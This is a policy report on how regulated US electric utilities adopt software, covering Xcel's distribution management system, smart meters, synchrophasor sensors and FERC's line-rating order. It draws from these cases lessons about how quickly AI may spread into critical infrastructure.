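# What slow software adoption by electric utilities implies about the spread of AI into critical infrastructure

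## How regulated utilities take up software, and the question about AI

Electric utilities, the companies and public bodies that deliver electricity to homes and businesses, have used software for decades to bill customers, plan new lines and run their networks. They have often taken years to bring a new program into service. That record is relevant to AI governance because it may indicate how quickly advanced AI will enter critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, transport and hospitals whose failure endangers life or the economy. If utilities adopt AI as slowly as they have adopted ordinary software, people may have years to find and fix its dangers before it controls much physical equipment. Observers disagree about whether utilities will adopt AI that slowly.

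### Who runs a power grid, and who pays for its software

A regulated utility holds a local monopoly on delivering electricity. It owns the poles, wires and substations in its area and bills customers. A system operator, such as PJM or MISO in the United States, balances supply and demand across a region minute by minute. A public commission in each state reviews the utility's prices and spending. Vendors make the equipment and write most of the software.

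The commission also decides what the utility may earn. In simplified form, allowed revenue equals operating expenses, depreciation and taxes, plus a set rate of return on the "rate base", the value of the investments the commission lets the utility count. The utility therefore recovers its expenses at cost but earns a profit on its investments. *The Power of Accounting* (2025) traces utilities' preference for software they could own to this rule, because the federal system of accounts traditionally treated a program on the utility's own computers as an asset and cloud computing as an operating expense. Travis Kavulla, then president of the national association of state regulators, described the same incentive to the trade publication Utility Dive (2016) and wanted the two kinds of software to compete on equal terms. Commissions can also allow less than a utility wants. The Minnesota Public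 Utilities Commission (2023) let Xcel Energy, which supplies Minneapolis and much of the state, raise its rates by about $306 million over three years, after the company had first asked for $677.7 million.

### One purchase, from proposal to control room

Xcel's filings in Minnesota document one program, an advanced distribution management system (ADMS), from start to finish. Nickell (2024), in *Direct Testimony and Schedules*, describes it as a set of applications that track the flow of power through the local network so that control-room staff can see and direct it. Before Xcel had the system, its staff knew little about what happened beyond the substations, and the company often had to send a worker to open or close a switch.

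A utility has to decide what it wants before it asks for money. NLR's *Voices of Experience*, a guide from a US national energy laboratory, starts with the business case, then covers the requirements and the choice of vendor. The software then competes for funding with everything else the company must pay for. Xcel Energy's *Grid Modernization Report* (2015) estimated costs of $9 million a year for three years, with the Minnesota system planned to enter use in 2018. Some projects stop at the budget stage. Hawaiian Electric's *Clearinghouse Pilot Final Report* (2025) says the company had set aside no money to improve a new program beyond its pilot because of "competing priorities".

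Commission approval can take two rounds. In Minnesota, a utility may ask the commission to certify a grid project, and once the project is certified, the utility can apply for a surcharge on customers' bills. The commission certified Xcel's advanced distribution management system (ADMS) in 2016 but did not approve recovery of its costs until September 2019 (Havumaki 2022, *Direct Testimony and Attachments of Ben Havumaki*). Xcel was therefore working on the system for about three years before it knew that customers would pay for it.

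A companion program, fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR), finds the damaged stretch of a line, opens switches to cut it off and reroutes power to the customers on either side. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Order Approving Pilot Program, Setting Reporting Requirements, and Denying Certification Request* (2018) rejected it because Xcel had neither shown that it was necessary nor quantified the savings to customers. The parties also disagreed about the cost of an outage. Xcel valued each minute without power at $0.76 per customer, while the state's commerce department derived $0.035 from the company's own service-quality terms. The attorney general's office added that Xcel was already meeting its reliability targets.

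The commission declined again in July 2020, and Xcel moved the request into a general review of its rates. In October 2022 Havumaki, a consultant testifying for the commerce department, recommended that customers pay for only the first three years of the rollout. He also explained that such software is hard to judge because it is new, its parts depend on one another, and the utility could usually do without it, which is seldom true of poles and wires. Landi (2022), in *Comments of the Minnesota Department of Commerce Division of Energy Resources*, counted at least three routes to approval and quoted the commission's admission that it had no clear statutory standard for assessing certification requests.

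A vendor's timetable can also delay or speed up adoption. Xcel planned to add some functions to the ADMS only as later versions of the software improved. Nickell reports that the manufacturer of Xcel's old meters would stop making replacement parts after 2022, and that this drove the timing of the whole modernisation programme, which includes the ADMS.

Testing came next. The ADMS had to exchange data with ten existing systems, including maps, weather data and customer records, and it would not work until Xcel had coordinated and tested those connections. Staff also had to check the equipment in the field. *Converging Communications, IT and OT* (LaCasse and Lysaker, 2018) describes a "point to point checkout" that involves field technicians, the communications network, the control centre and several kinds of engineer. Xcel is not unusual. *Powering Innovation* (DISTRIBUTECH, 2026), a conference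 session on a similar project at Exelon, describes a first release that gave remote monitoring and control to four operating companies but a distribution management system to only one. In February 2026 Exelon was still working on the second release, which extends that system to all four.

Finally, people have to learn the new system. Xcel's plan included a simulator covering every distribution substation and local line, where operators could practise for normal days and emergencies. Employees need training on office software too. The Hawaii Public Utilities Commission listed training for over 650 employees as part of a new customer information system.

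Xcel had planned to finish in 2018, but by then LaCasse and Lysaker were giving 2020 as the date for Minnesota. The software went into production in October 2020. Two control centres began using it in April 2021 and the third in September (Londo 2022, *Integrated Distribution Planning at Northern States Power Company*). That was about six years after the proposal and three years behind the plan. Certification took little of that time, since it came the year after Xcel filed. Most of the time went on the design, data, connections, testing and training that followed. The long wait for a decision on costs may have slowed that work, but the dates alone don't show by how much.

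Xcel moved faster with LoadSEER, a program that forecasts demand on local lines. Londo's timeline runs from August 2019 to the program's use in the 2021 round of planning. LoadSEER doesn't operate any switches, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Office computing and operational technology

Utilities distinguish office computing, which handles information and includes email, databases and corporate networks, from operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Operational technology includes the ADMS, the sensors on a line and the controller inside a switch. A language model that drafts letters to customers is office computing, but it would become operational technology if the utility connected it to its switches.

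LaCasse and Lysaker, who both worked on Xcel's grid, stress how different the demands on operational systems are. Agreements for these systems may require "four nines" or "five nines" of availability (99.99 or 99.999 per cent), which allows about 53 minutes or five minutes of downtime a year, so engineers cannot install updates whenever they like. Security is also harder. Utilities had managed some field devices remotely for years with no control over which users had access, and each of those thousands of devices gives an attacker a way in.

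Some of the obstacles are about people. Distribution engineers trained in power systems now need to know programming and network security. Departments that rarely dealt with each other have to agree on who owns a networking device once a crew has installed it on a pole. Better software does not remove these problems, and they would arise with AI as well.

### Measuring the pace

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define adoption as the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion as the broader social process through which the level of adoption rises. Here, adoption means one organisation's decision to use a technology, and diffusion means its spread through a whole sector or society. Xcel adopted an ADMS, but one company's filings cannot show whether such systems have diffused through the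 American power industry.

The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and a stated share of organisations using it. Both dates need careful definition. Xcel's adoption could date from the certification in 2016, the first production software in 2020 or the last control centre in 2021, a range of five years for a single purchase.

Counting adopters can also hide how little they use a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, though it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. A utility can likewise use a technology in only some of its facilities. In 2015 Xcel had remote monitoring and control in 120 of its Minnesota distribution substations, which served 92 per cent of its customers there. The other 98 had none, and Xcel planned to equip three or four a year, which would take 25 to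 33 years. Any survey of utilities would already have counted Xcel as a user.

### Four levels of use

How much authority an organisation gives to software matters at least as much as when it buys it. The cases in later sections all fall somewhere on this scale:

| Level of use | What the software does | Example from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Handles records and documents | A customer information system |
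| Planning | Informs decisions about the months or years ahead | LoadSEER's forecasts of demand on local lines |
| Advice to operators | Recommends an action now, which a person carries out | FLISR in advisory mode, proposing which switches to open and close |
| Unattended control | Acts on equipment without a person approving each action | FLISR in automatic mode, operating the switches itself |

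FLISR appears twice because Xcel meant to move it from one level to the next. Under the proposal Xcel filed in November 2017, the program would at first only work out the best order of switching. It would run automatically once Xcel was satisfied that nobody needed to step in. The equipment would stay much the same, but the program would make the final decision, leaving people less chance to catch a mistake.

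A technology need not move up the scale one step at a time. By 2015 Xcel already had FLISR on its 34.5-kilovolt lines, with switches that isolated faults and restored power automatically, and it credited the program with saving customers nearly 15 million minutes of outage over 2013 and 2014. Yet its Minnesota control rooms did not get a full live model of the network until 2021. Utilities do let software control equipment, at least when the task is as narrow as isolating a fault, so they will not necessarily try AI in the office first and on the equipment last.

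### The dispute, and why utilities are a useful test

Some people expect institutional friction to keep AI out of dangerous roles long enough for society to manage the risk. This friction is the delay caused by rules, approvals, purchasing, testing and habit rather than by the technology's limits. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns already slow AI's spread in high-stakes work, and they predict that its spread there will remain slow.

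Others expect pressure to speed up adoption. Demand for electricity is rising, partly because of data centres. Companies fear falling behind their competitors, and grid operators must maintain the power supply throughout. On this view, organisations that once spent six years on a control system will find ways to finish in one year, and will give AI more authority before they understand how it fails.

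Both sides are arguing about deployment risk, the chance of harm from putting an AI system into use. Attackers who use AI against the grid are a different problem, and a utility's slowness to buy software doesn't slow them down.

Utilities are a good place to test these expectations because they have to explain their decisions publicly. The record for Xcel's software includes the planned and actual dates, a cost estimate, critics' objections and the commission's reasons for saying no. Few private companies leave such a record. Safety is also at stake, since a wrong switching command can black out a neighbourhood or put current through a line that a crew believes is dead.

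Utilities could be a poor reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go) for the spread of AI, mainly because they are monopolies. No rival could take Xcel's customers while it spent six years on a control system, and a commission that refuses a program doesn't risk driving customers to a competitor. A freight company or a private hospital group may not have that protection. Utilities' long delays may therefore overstate how long AI will take to spread in industries where companies lose customers by waiting.

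## Smart meters and grid sensors: bought with public money, used slowly

Smart meters, unlike Xcel's control system, have been counted across the whole American industry for many years. A smart meter records a customer's electricity use at least every hour and sends the readings to the utility at least once a day. It depends on a communications network and software that stores the readings and passes them to the billing and outage systems. Many utilities already had an older device, the automated meter reader, which sends readings one way and is useful only for billing. Official statistics don't count automated meter readers as smart meters.

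### How fast utilities installed smart meters

American utilities had 6.7 million smart meters at the end of 2007, or 4.7 per cent of all meters, according to the *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* by the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that oversees interstate electricity markets. The share rose to 40.5 per cent in 2014, 51.9 per cent in 2017 and 76.8 per cent by the end of 2023, when 128.4 million of 167.2 million meters were smart meters.

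The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the 2009 stimulus law, gave the Department of Energy's electricity office $4.5 billion to modernise the grid. Most of it went to projects chosen by competition, and the winners put in at least as much of their own money, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Advancement of Synchrophasor Technology* (2016). In *Leveraging Advanced Metering Infrastructure To Save Energy* (2020), Gold, Waters and York put the main programme, the Smart Grid Investment Grants, at $3.4 billion and credit it with much of the early growth in smart meters.

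The timing fits that account, since utilities had 12.8 million smart meters at the end of 2009 and 37.3 million two years later. But the number had also nearly doubled between 2007 and 2009, when little of the grant money could have been paid out, so the grants probably sped up a rollout that had already begun. They also made proposals easier to defend, because when the federal government covers up to half the cost of a project, the utility needs less money from its customers, which gives the commission less reason to refuse.

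### Fitting a curve to the record

Forecasters often describe diffusion with a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. Growth starts slowly because few people have the technology, speeds up as others copy them, and slows again as the number of people without it shrinks. If p is the share of meters that are smart and t is the date, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(t − t0)

Here t0 is the date when the share reaches one half, and r sets the speed. The left-hand side rises in a straight line over time, so two data points are enough to find r.

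The log-odds rose from ln(0.047/0.953), or −3.01, in 2007 to ln(0.768/0.232), or 1.20, in 2023. That is a rise of 4.21 in 16 years, so r is about 0.26 a year. Going from 10 to 90 per cent requires a rise of 2 ln 9, or 4.39, which takes about 17 years at that rate. The halfway date works out to mid-2019.

A curve drawn through two points will always match those two points. The years between them are the real test:

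| End of year | Actual share | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 2009 | 8.7% | 7.7% |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| 2014 | 40.5% | 23.7% |
| 2017 | 51.9% | 40.6% |
| 2020 | 64.6% | 60.1% |
| 2023 | 76.8% | 76.8% |

The curve is badly wrong in the middle. Some of the jump in 2011 may be an artefact, because the series switches there from FERC's survey, which gave 22.9 per cent for that year, to data from the Energy Information Administration (EIA). But the switch accounts for only three points of the gap, which was 17 points by 2014.

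The speed fell after 2014. Fitting to 2007 and 2014 alone gives an r of 0.37 a year, and fitting to 2014 and 2023 gives 0.18. A forecast based on the first seven years would have predicted that 95 per cent of meters would be smart by 2023, 18 points above the actual share. Extrapolating from the first years of AI adoption risks the same overestimate, particularly if subsidies or a burst of investment drove those years.

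From 2014 onwards, the share rose at a nearly constant rate, averaging four percentage points a year and never less than 2.4 or more than 5.1. The number of meters utilities added each year was even steadier, staying between 7.9 and 8.3 million from 2017 to 2022, including 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

Smart meter numbers have grown in a straight line because each utility decides once, for all its customers, and then spends years on the installation. The logistic formula assumes instead that adopters persuade others, so growth should be fastest near the halfway mark. Gold and colleagues found that by 2018 slightly more than half of the 52 largest utilities by sales had smart meters for most of their customers. Four had them for between 30 and 80 per cent, and the rest for 17 per cent or less, including ten with none at all. The national total is therefore the sum of a few dozen large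 projects and many small ones that started in different years. In 2023 PacifiCorp's project in Utah alone accounted for about 850,000 of the 9.1 million meters that utilities added across the country.

On this reading, the pace depends on how many projects commissions approve each year and how many meters crews can install. Utilities may instead mostly wait for their old equipment to wear out. At four percentage points a year, they would replace every meter in 25 years, a plausible working life for the older kind. The grants could also have pulled purchases forward from the late 2010s, which would make the early years look fast and the later ones slow. The national totals fit all of these explanations, and each may be partly true.

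### Why New England has so few

Smart meter adoption varies widely by region. In West South Central, the census division that contains Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana, 90.1 per cent of meters were smart in 2023. New England, at 25.4 per cent, was the only division below half. New England's utilities added 96,000 smart meters that year, while those in West South Central added 1.2 million, even though most of their meters were already smart.

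Regulators caused some of New England's delay. Massachusetts, the region's most populous state, turned down utilities' smart meter proposals in 2018. The Rhode Island commission approved Rhode Island Energy's plan in May 2025, but it refused the new charge the company wanted to add to bills, capped the capital costs the company could recover at $15.3 million, and kept the meter data management system out of the rate base. These terms give the company little financial reason to spend generously on the software that would make the meters useful.

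Refusals can't be the whole explanation. Gold and colleagues list others from about the same time in Kentucky, Virginia and New Mexico, yet the divisions that contain Kentucky and Virginia are both above 80 per cent. A utility's existing equipment also matters, and buying one technology early can delay the purchase of its successor by a decade or more. A company with automated meter readers has already saved most of the labour of reading meters in person, which is usually a large part of the case for buying smart ones. If it replaces the old devices before the end of their useful lives, it must also write off their remaining value. Rhode Island Energy was in this position, and so was Kentucky Power, which won its commission's approval only in July 2025.

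Installing smart meters can take years after regulators approve them. Kentucky Power plans to install its meters between 2026 and the end of 2029. In November 2020, New York's commission approved National Grid's plan to install meters in upstate New York over about six years, roughly as long as Xcel needed for its control system in Minnesota. Customers can also slow installation. A Colorado law of May 2025 requires utilities to write to households 90, 60 and 30 days before installing a smart meter and to tell them they may refuse it.

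### What utilities do with the readings

Installing a meter is different from using what it records. Gold and colleagues, writing for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, asked the 52 largest utilities which of six energy-saving uses they had in place in 2018. They then listed the 26 that had smart meters for at least a quarter of their customers and at least one of the uses:

| Use of meter data | Utilities, out of 26 |
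|---|---|
| Reports that compare or explain a customer's usage, to change behaviour | 22 |
| Prices that vary by time of day | 22 |
| Feedback on usage in near real time | 14 |
| Trimming voltage on local lines to save energy | 9 |
| Separating a household's usage into appliances, to target advice | 9 |
| Buildings that adjust their demand to suit the grid | 5 |

Only Portland General Electric and Southern California Edison had all six. Ten of the 26 had one or two. The most common uses involved sending customers information or changing the tariff. Uses that required software to interact with equipment, such as lowering voltage slightly, were much rarer.

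The survey records only whether a use existed, so a utility with a time-of-day tariff for a few hundred customers would count as having that use. The answers also depended on who replied. Southern California Edison first reported one use and later told the researchers it had all six, so other companies may also have under-reported. All six uses concern saving energy, but utilities bought the meters mainly to cut the cost of reading them and to find outages faster, and they did see returns in those areas. The municipal utility in Chattanooga saved $1.6 million a year by reading meters and providing some services remotely. Utilities used the meters for work they already did and were slower to adopt new uses.

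Gold and colleagues attribute the unused potential to departments that don't share data, a shortage of staff with the right skills, and unclear rules about who may see the readings. They recommend that commissions tie shareholders' returns to the benefits that customers actually receive. This would address a gap in the incentives, because once the meters are in the rate base, the utility earns its return on them whether or not anybody analyses the data.

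Newer figures suggest that utilities are making more use of smart meters, though from a low level. The best measure is the number of customers on time-varying prices, because hourly readings make such prices possible and FERC counts customers rather than utilities. In 2023, 18.2 million customers were on these prices, up from 15.6 million the year before. They made up about 11 per cent of US electricity customers, while 77 per cent of meters were smart. FERC's staff conclude that a lack of meters may no longer be the main obstacle.

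Consumers Energy in Michigan added 1.5 million customers, over half of the year's national net gain, while enrolment fell in the Pacific and South Atlantic divisions. The jump probably reflects a change in the company's standard tariff, since customers rarely volunteer in such numbers. Many regulators still leave the choice to the customer. In May 2025, for example, Minnesota's commission accepted a voluntary time-of-use rate for Xcel's households. Use can therefore spread quickly once somebody with authority changes the default, but it can stay low for years without that change. The same could happen with AI tools that a utility has already bought and installed.

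FERC's figures on peak demand are weaker evidence of the same pattern. Between 2022 and 2023 the number of smart meters rose by 7.6 per cent, but the demand that utilities could cut at peak times through their customer programmes rose by only 0.3 per cent. Some of those programmes, such as contracts to interrupt supply to factories, long predate smart meters, so one shouldn't expect the two numbers to move together exactly.

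### The 2003 blackout and the sensors that followed

The 2009 stimulus paid for smart meters at the edge of the grid. In response to an earlier blackout, it also paid for sensors on the high-voltage lines that carry power between regions.

On 14 August 2003 a failure in Ohio set off a chain reaction across 600 miles and left 50 million people without power, according to T&D World's *The Pulse of the Grid* (2013). A joint American and Canadian task force found that the key causes included operators' poor awareness of what was happening on the grid and their inadequate software tools. These findings led to RTBPTF's *Real-Time Tools Survey Analysis and Recommendations* (2008), a three-year industry study of control-room software. Federal support for better grid sensors fulfilled one of the recommendations that followed the blackout, according to T&D World's *Let's Put Synchrophaser Data to Work*.

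The sensors are called phasor measurement units, and their readings are called synchrophasors. Each unit measures the voltage and current waves at one point on the grid, usually 30 to 60 times a second, and uses satellite time to stamp each reading to within a microsecond. Conventional monitoring often reports only every four to six seconds. The synchronized timestamps let engineers compare waves at places hundreds of miles apart and see the grid as a whole. Engineers can also detect oscillations, rhythmic swings in power that are too fast for conventional monitoring to capture and can grow until equipment disconnects.

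The 2014 *Synchrophasor Technology Fact Sheet* cites analysts who believe that synchrophasor sensors could have prevented the 2003 blackout. Its publisher, the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI), is a volunteer group of utilities, vendors and researchers that exists to promote the technology. The claim also depends on operators watching the new displays and knowing what to do.

The sensors were installed quickly. NASPI's project manager, Alison Silverstein, had expected the work to take ten years or more, but said after the grants that it would take half that time or less, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NASPI and Synchrophasor Technologies* (2011). There were about 250 sensors before the grants, many of them research models. The EIA reported about 500 on the network in March 2012 and expected about 1,000 by the end of 2014, but there were already almost 1,700 by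 October of that year. *Synchrophasor Applications for Wide Area Monitoring and Control*, a discussion paper from about 2015 by Overholt, Uhlen and colleagues, gives a count of nearly 2,000.

Sources disagree about the starting number. NASPI counts 200 networked research sensors in 2009, while Overholt and colleagues say fewer than 500 were installed, perhaps because they include sensors that weren't connected to anything. Even from the higher starting figure, the number had quadrupled in about six years. Federal grants for the sensors came to $165 million, and industry contributions brought the total to more than $357 million.

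The U.S. Department of Energy concluded that operators now had nearly complete visibility of the American high-voltage network. The data did cover nearly all of the network, but this doesn't show whether operators looked at it.

### Slow entry into the control room

Engineers first used synchrophasors for work that was not urgent. After a disturbance, they used the time stamps to reconstruct the sequence of events, and they checked their computer models of power plants against the measurements. When EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, surveyed 13 companies, the most common applications were analysis after an event, monitoring of the system's condition and voltage stability. On this report's scale of authority, analysis of past events is closest to planning, because a mistake wastes time but somebody can correct it before it affects the grid.

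It was harder to get the sensors used in control rooms. Overholt and colleagues describe a "confidence gap" between using the sensors for analysis and trusting them for critical operations. They say closing it requires protection against cyber-attack and backup sources of precise time in case the satellite signal fails. Norway had the same experience without the American grants. Its grid analysts were the first to make real use of the sensors, while its control-room operators were reluctant to accept applications based on them.

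The operators had some good reasons. TCIPG's *Synchrophasor Data Quality*, which describes a research project on measurement errors, notes that operators widely reported missing or untrustworthy data as a significant obstacle. An analyst can work around a gap in the record the next day, but an operator who sees a false alarm at a critical moment may open the wrong line, and one who sees many will stop looking at the screen.

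The system operators wanted the measurements, but transmission companies owned the substations, so the operators had to arrange every installation through those companies (IEEE Electrification, 2021).

Some control rooms did use the sensors to advise dispatchers. By 2016, the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, had synchrophasor displays on its control-centre wall, along with written procedures for how dispatchers should respond to oscillations (BPA (2016)). The procedures matter as much as the displays, because dispatchers can't do much about an oscillation they see without an agreed response.

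It is hard to tell how many others have followed. In an undated NASPI survey about training needs, 89 per cent of respondents from transmission companies said their firms used the technology. But only 11 per cent of the people contacted replied, and users were presumably more likely to answer. "Using" it could also mean anything from one engineer's archive to a wall of live displays. *Control Room Solutions Task Team Report* (Hopson and Nugent, 2026), a presentation to NASPI's members in April, listed an update of the industry survey of control-room use only as a possible future activity.

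Other documents from 2026 suggest that control-room use of the sensors is still patchy, about twelve years after most of them were installed. In January, the first priority of NASPI's control-room team was still to find and resolve whatever was impeding the use of synchrophasors in operations (Hopson and Nugent (2026), *Control Room Solutions Task Team*). In July, a roadmap for bringing the measurements into real-time operations was still listed as "wrapping up soon" (NASPI (2026)). The same month, *NASPI Update* reported that a training package for utility staff was in first draft, with release planned for October (Follum (2026)).

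No general rule requires utilities to use these sensors, either. A NASPI task force wants the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, to require real-time monitoring of stability. In January the task force planned to draft the formal request by June, but NASPI's *Real-Time Stability Monitoring SAR* (2026), a slide deck from July, lists the draft for the autumn. The task force was also still asking members for a paragraph or two on how they used their own sensors. Drafting the request only starts the process, so any requirement is likely to be years away.

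These documents come from people who want the technology used more and therefore emphasize what is missing. They probably didn't invent the problem, though, because NASPI would gain more from reporting success. The delay cannot be wholly technical either. NASPI's *Real-Time Stability Monitoring SAR Task Force Plan* reports that grid companies in Iceland, Brazil and the United Kingdom already rely on such sensors to monitor stability in real time. Iceland and Great Britain have island grids, where the sudden loss of a power station is more dangerous, so their operators may have had a stronger reason to learn the new tools.

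### Sensors that act without an operator

A few utilities let synchrophasor systems act without an operator early on, as Xcel had done with its fault-isolating switches. In 2013 Bonneville's network was the only one in the western United States designed to take automatic action within a fraction of a second, according to T&D World. That was three years before the agency described its wall displays and operating procedures, and before many control rooms used the measurements at all.

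A live power line that breaks and falls on dry ground can start a wildfire. San Diego Gas & Electric pioneered a method that uses synchrophasors to detect a broken line and cut its power before it lands. An object dropped from ten metres lands in about a second and a half, so the company had to let the software act without an operator's approval. A commercial version is now on sale, according to *Phasor Measurement Units (PMU) and Wide Area Monitoring Systems (WAMS)* (2024), a presentation by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT.

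A 2023 summary from CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, draws the same distinction between guidance for operators, which typically works over five to fifteen minutes, and automated action "without a human in the loop". CIGRE's 2025 summary, *Review of Advancements in Synchrophasor Measurement Applications*, describes significant progress in automatic protection and control across wide areas, though use on local networks is still emerging. Neither summary gives the number of utilities with such systems in service, which is probably a small minority of those with sensors.

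Utilities were slow to adopt software that advises operators, partly because it depends on people. Staff need training and have to divide their attention among more displays, and managers have to write a procedure for every new kind of alarm. Automatic protection avoids most of that work. Engineers have to show that the software will act whenever it should and at no other time, and they can do that for a task as narrow as responding to a falling wire. The obstacles that kept synchrophasors out of control rooms would therefore do little to slow the adoption of an AI system designed to act faster than people can. Showing that such a system is reliable would be much harder, however, if its task were as broad as running a regional grid.

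## Hourly power line ratings: a federal order that waited for software

No rule requires American utilities to use the sensors they installed after the 2003 blackout, but a rule does require another control-room change that looks much smaller. In December 2021, FERC ordered the companies that run the high-voltage grid to update each line's power limit every hour, using the forecast air temperature. It gave them until July 2025. By the end of March 2026, only one of the six regional system operators that had to comply had finished.

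### Why a cold line can carry more

Current heats a power line, and the surrounding air cools it. A wire that gets too hot stretches and sags towards whatever is beneath it, and long overheating weakens the metal. Engineers therefore choose a maximum temperature for the wire and work out how much current would bring it there. The heating rises with the square of the current. The cooling rises, roughly, with the difference in temperature between the wire and the air. When the two balance,

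I²R = k(Tc − Ta)

Here I is the current, R is the wire's resistance, Tc is the wire's temperature, Ta is the air temperature, and k is how easily heat escapes. With Tc at its maximum, the largest safe current is proportional to the square root of Tc − Ta.

Suppose a wire has a limit of 100°C and its owner has rated it for air at 40°C, a difference of 60 degrees. On a 10°C day the difference is 90 degrees, so the wire can safely carry about 22 per cent more than its rated current (√(90/60) ≈ 1.22). On a 45°C afternoon the difference shrinks to 55 degrees, and the safe current is about 4 per cent below the rating. The gain is larger for wires with lower temperature limits, and a wire with a limit of 75°C would gain 36 per cent on the same 10°C day.

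This calculation leaves out wind, which can cool a wire far more than a drop in air temperature does, and sunlight, which heats it. It also ignores the heat that the wire radiates, which doesn't rise linearly with temperature. The component with the lowest rating, which may not be the wire, sets the limit for the whole circuit. Entergy, a utility in the South, told FERC that the ratings of many relays, circuit breakers and other devices don't change with the weather. If one of those devices sets the limit, colder air doesn't raise the circuit's rating.

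Most owners used to give each line a static rating, which stays the same all year, or a seasonal one. Both assume something close to the worst heat. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), usually called Order 881, defines an ambient-adjusted rating as one that applies for no more than an hour, reflects an up-to-date temperature forecast, leaves out the sun's heat at night, and is updated at least hourly. A dynamic line rating also uses wind, cloud cover, or measurements of the line's tension or sag.

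Ratings affect electricity bills through congestion: when a line reaches its limit, the system operator has to turn down a cheap power station on one side and turn up a more expensive one on the other. Static ratings are usually too low, because the air is usually cooler than the owner assumed, and this causes unnecessary congestion. Much less often, the air is hotter than assumed and the rating is too high, which can damage equipment.

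### Some companies needed no order

American Electric Power, which owns lines in several regions, told FERC that it had used ambient-adjusted ratings in real-time operations for decades. All six of Exelon's utilities used them, and the company reported no harm to safety or reliability. They were also common among the owners whose lines PJM operates, and in most of Texas. Tacoma Power, a public utility in Washington State, moved more gradually, from static ratings to seasonal ones in 2007 and then to a version of ambient-adjusted ratings in 2017, according to Filleau (2026).

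In MISO's region, which runs down the middle of the country, owners adjusted only 8 per cent of their ratings for temperature. FERC's order takes that figure from Potomac Economics, the independent firm that monitors MISO's market. MISO had put the subject on its list of planned improvements in 2016. The physics was the same as in PJM, so little of the gap can be due to engineering.

Potomac Economics gave another explanation, that owners have little or no financial reason to supply better ratings. A utility earns a return on a new line but nothing extra for carrying more power on an old one. A group of industrial customers suggested, without naming any cases, that some owners might deliberately set ratings too low to protect their own power stations from competition or to make new lines look necessary.

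### The deadline and the extensions

FERC's staff published a paper on line ratings in August 2019, and the commission proposed a rule in November 2020. Under the proposal, owners would have had one year to adjust the ratings of lines with a history of congestion and two years for the rest. Most owners who commented wanted three years for the congested lines alone. FERC gave them three years for all lines, with no earlier deadline for congested ones. It reasoned that congestion is hard to predict, especially in emergencies, and that once the software exists, using it for another line costs very little.

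The order took effect on 14 March 2022. Companies had 120 days, until 12 July 2022, to file their plans and three more years to carry them out. The deadline for carrying them out was therefore 12 July 2025, although Utility Dive has given it as 17 July.

The system operators had told FERC beforehand how long they thought the work would take. Commissioner David Rosner later listed the extensions in a statement published by FERC in June 2025, so one can compare the two:

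| System operator | Time it expected to need | Date after extension |
|---|---|---|
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest) | One to two years, as FERC proposed | 15 April 2026 |
| SPP (central plains) | Two years after filing its plan | 1 September 2026 |
| ISO New England | More than one year | 15 December 2026 |
| CAISO (California) | 18 months after filing its plan | 17 December 2026 |
| MISO (central states) | Until the end of 2024 | 31 December 2028 at the latest |
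| NYISO (New York) | Gave no date | 31 December 2028 at the latest |

Counting from the July 2022 filings, California estimated that it would be ready in early 2024 and SPP in the middle of that year. California's date has since slipped by almost three years, SPP's by about two and MISO's by four. The delays are partly due to FERC, whose final order added requirements that were not in the proposal, including separate emergency ratings and a searchable five-year record of every rating. Even so, these organisations knew their own systems and had good reason to ask for plenty of time, and those that named a date still asked for too little. This is a reason to be cautious about companies' own announcements of when they will have AI in service.

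PJM switched to the new ratings on 4 March 2026, six weeks before its extended deadline. RTO Insider's *SPP MOPC Briefs* (2025) reports that SPP's committee agreed in January 2025 to seek more time. In March 2026, SPP still expected to start on 1 September. ISO New England and CAISO were then keeping to their December dates, according to Utility Dive.

### What the operators were waiting for

New England's line owners and its system operator, ISO New England, were waiting for a new software portal. The owners needed it to send in their ratings, and the operator needed it to pass those ratings to its markets. In their request for more time, which FERC (2025) summarises, ISO New England and the owners blamed late delivery by the vendor, followed by bugs in the first release. They also attributed some of the delay to FERC's June 2023 instruction that ISO New England store ratings for the owners'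 local services as well as its own, which made the software more complicated. None of the owners could finish their own testing until the portal worked.

New York's grid operator, NYISO, was already replacing the hardware and software that run its control room and markets. It had expected to finish by the end of 2023, but early work showed that the project would take years. The old platform's operating systems were due to reach the end of their life in 2024, and extended vendor support would end in June 2026. NYISO told FERC (2024) that any ratings software it wrote for the old platform would be ready only in 2025 and would be incompatible with the new one. The ratings work therefore had to follow the replacement. NYISO estimated that it would take another two and a half to three years, and nobody filed an objection.

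California's grid operator, CAISO, expected code from its vendors in the third quarter of 2025. It would then test the code, run a market simulation and put the software into service in the first half of 2026. It asked for a deadline of December 2026 as a precaution, and also because the same staff and vendors were working on two large changes to its day-ahead market during 2025. FERC (2025) gave the owners of California's lines until 15 October 2027 because some were replacing their own control systems, and some had automatic protection schemes that might need new relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when something goes wrong.

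All the new dates fall outside June, July and August, when demand peaks in most of the country. But none of these three operators mentioned the summer in its reasons.

Smaller companies also asked for more time. Cube Yadkin Transmission, a line owner with only a few facilities, requested an extension six weeks before the deadline so that it could write its own procedures and train its staff (FERC, *Cube Yadkin Transmission LLC Notice of Motion to Withdraw Compliance Filing*, 2025).

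Other transmission providers finished on time. OATI, a software vendor, announced that six had its ratings product in commercial operation before 12 July 2025, including Southern Company, Idaho Power and the Bonneville Power Administration. Bonneville finished with one day to spare. Both Bonneville and Southern had complained that FERC's original schedule was too short. A vendor has little reason to publicize problems, but the dates are easy to check, and Bonneville's manager confirmed the agency's date.

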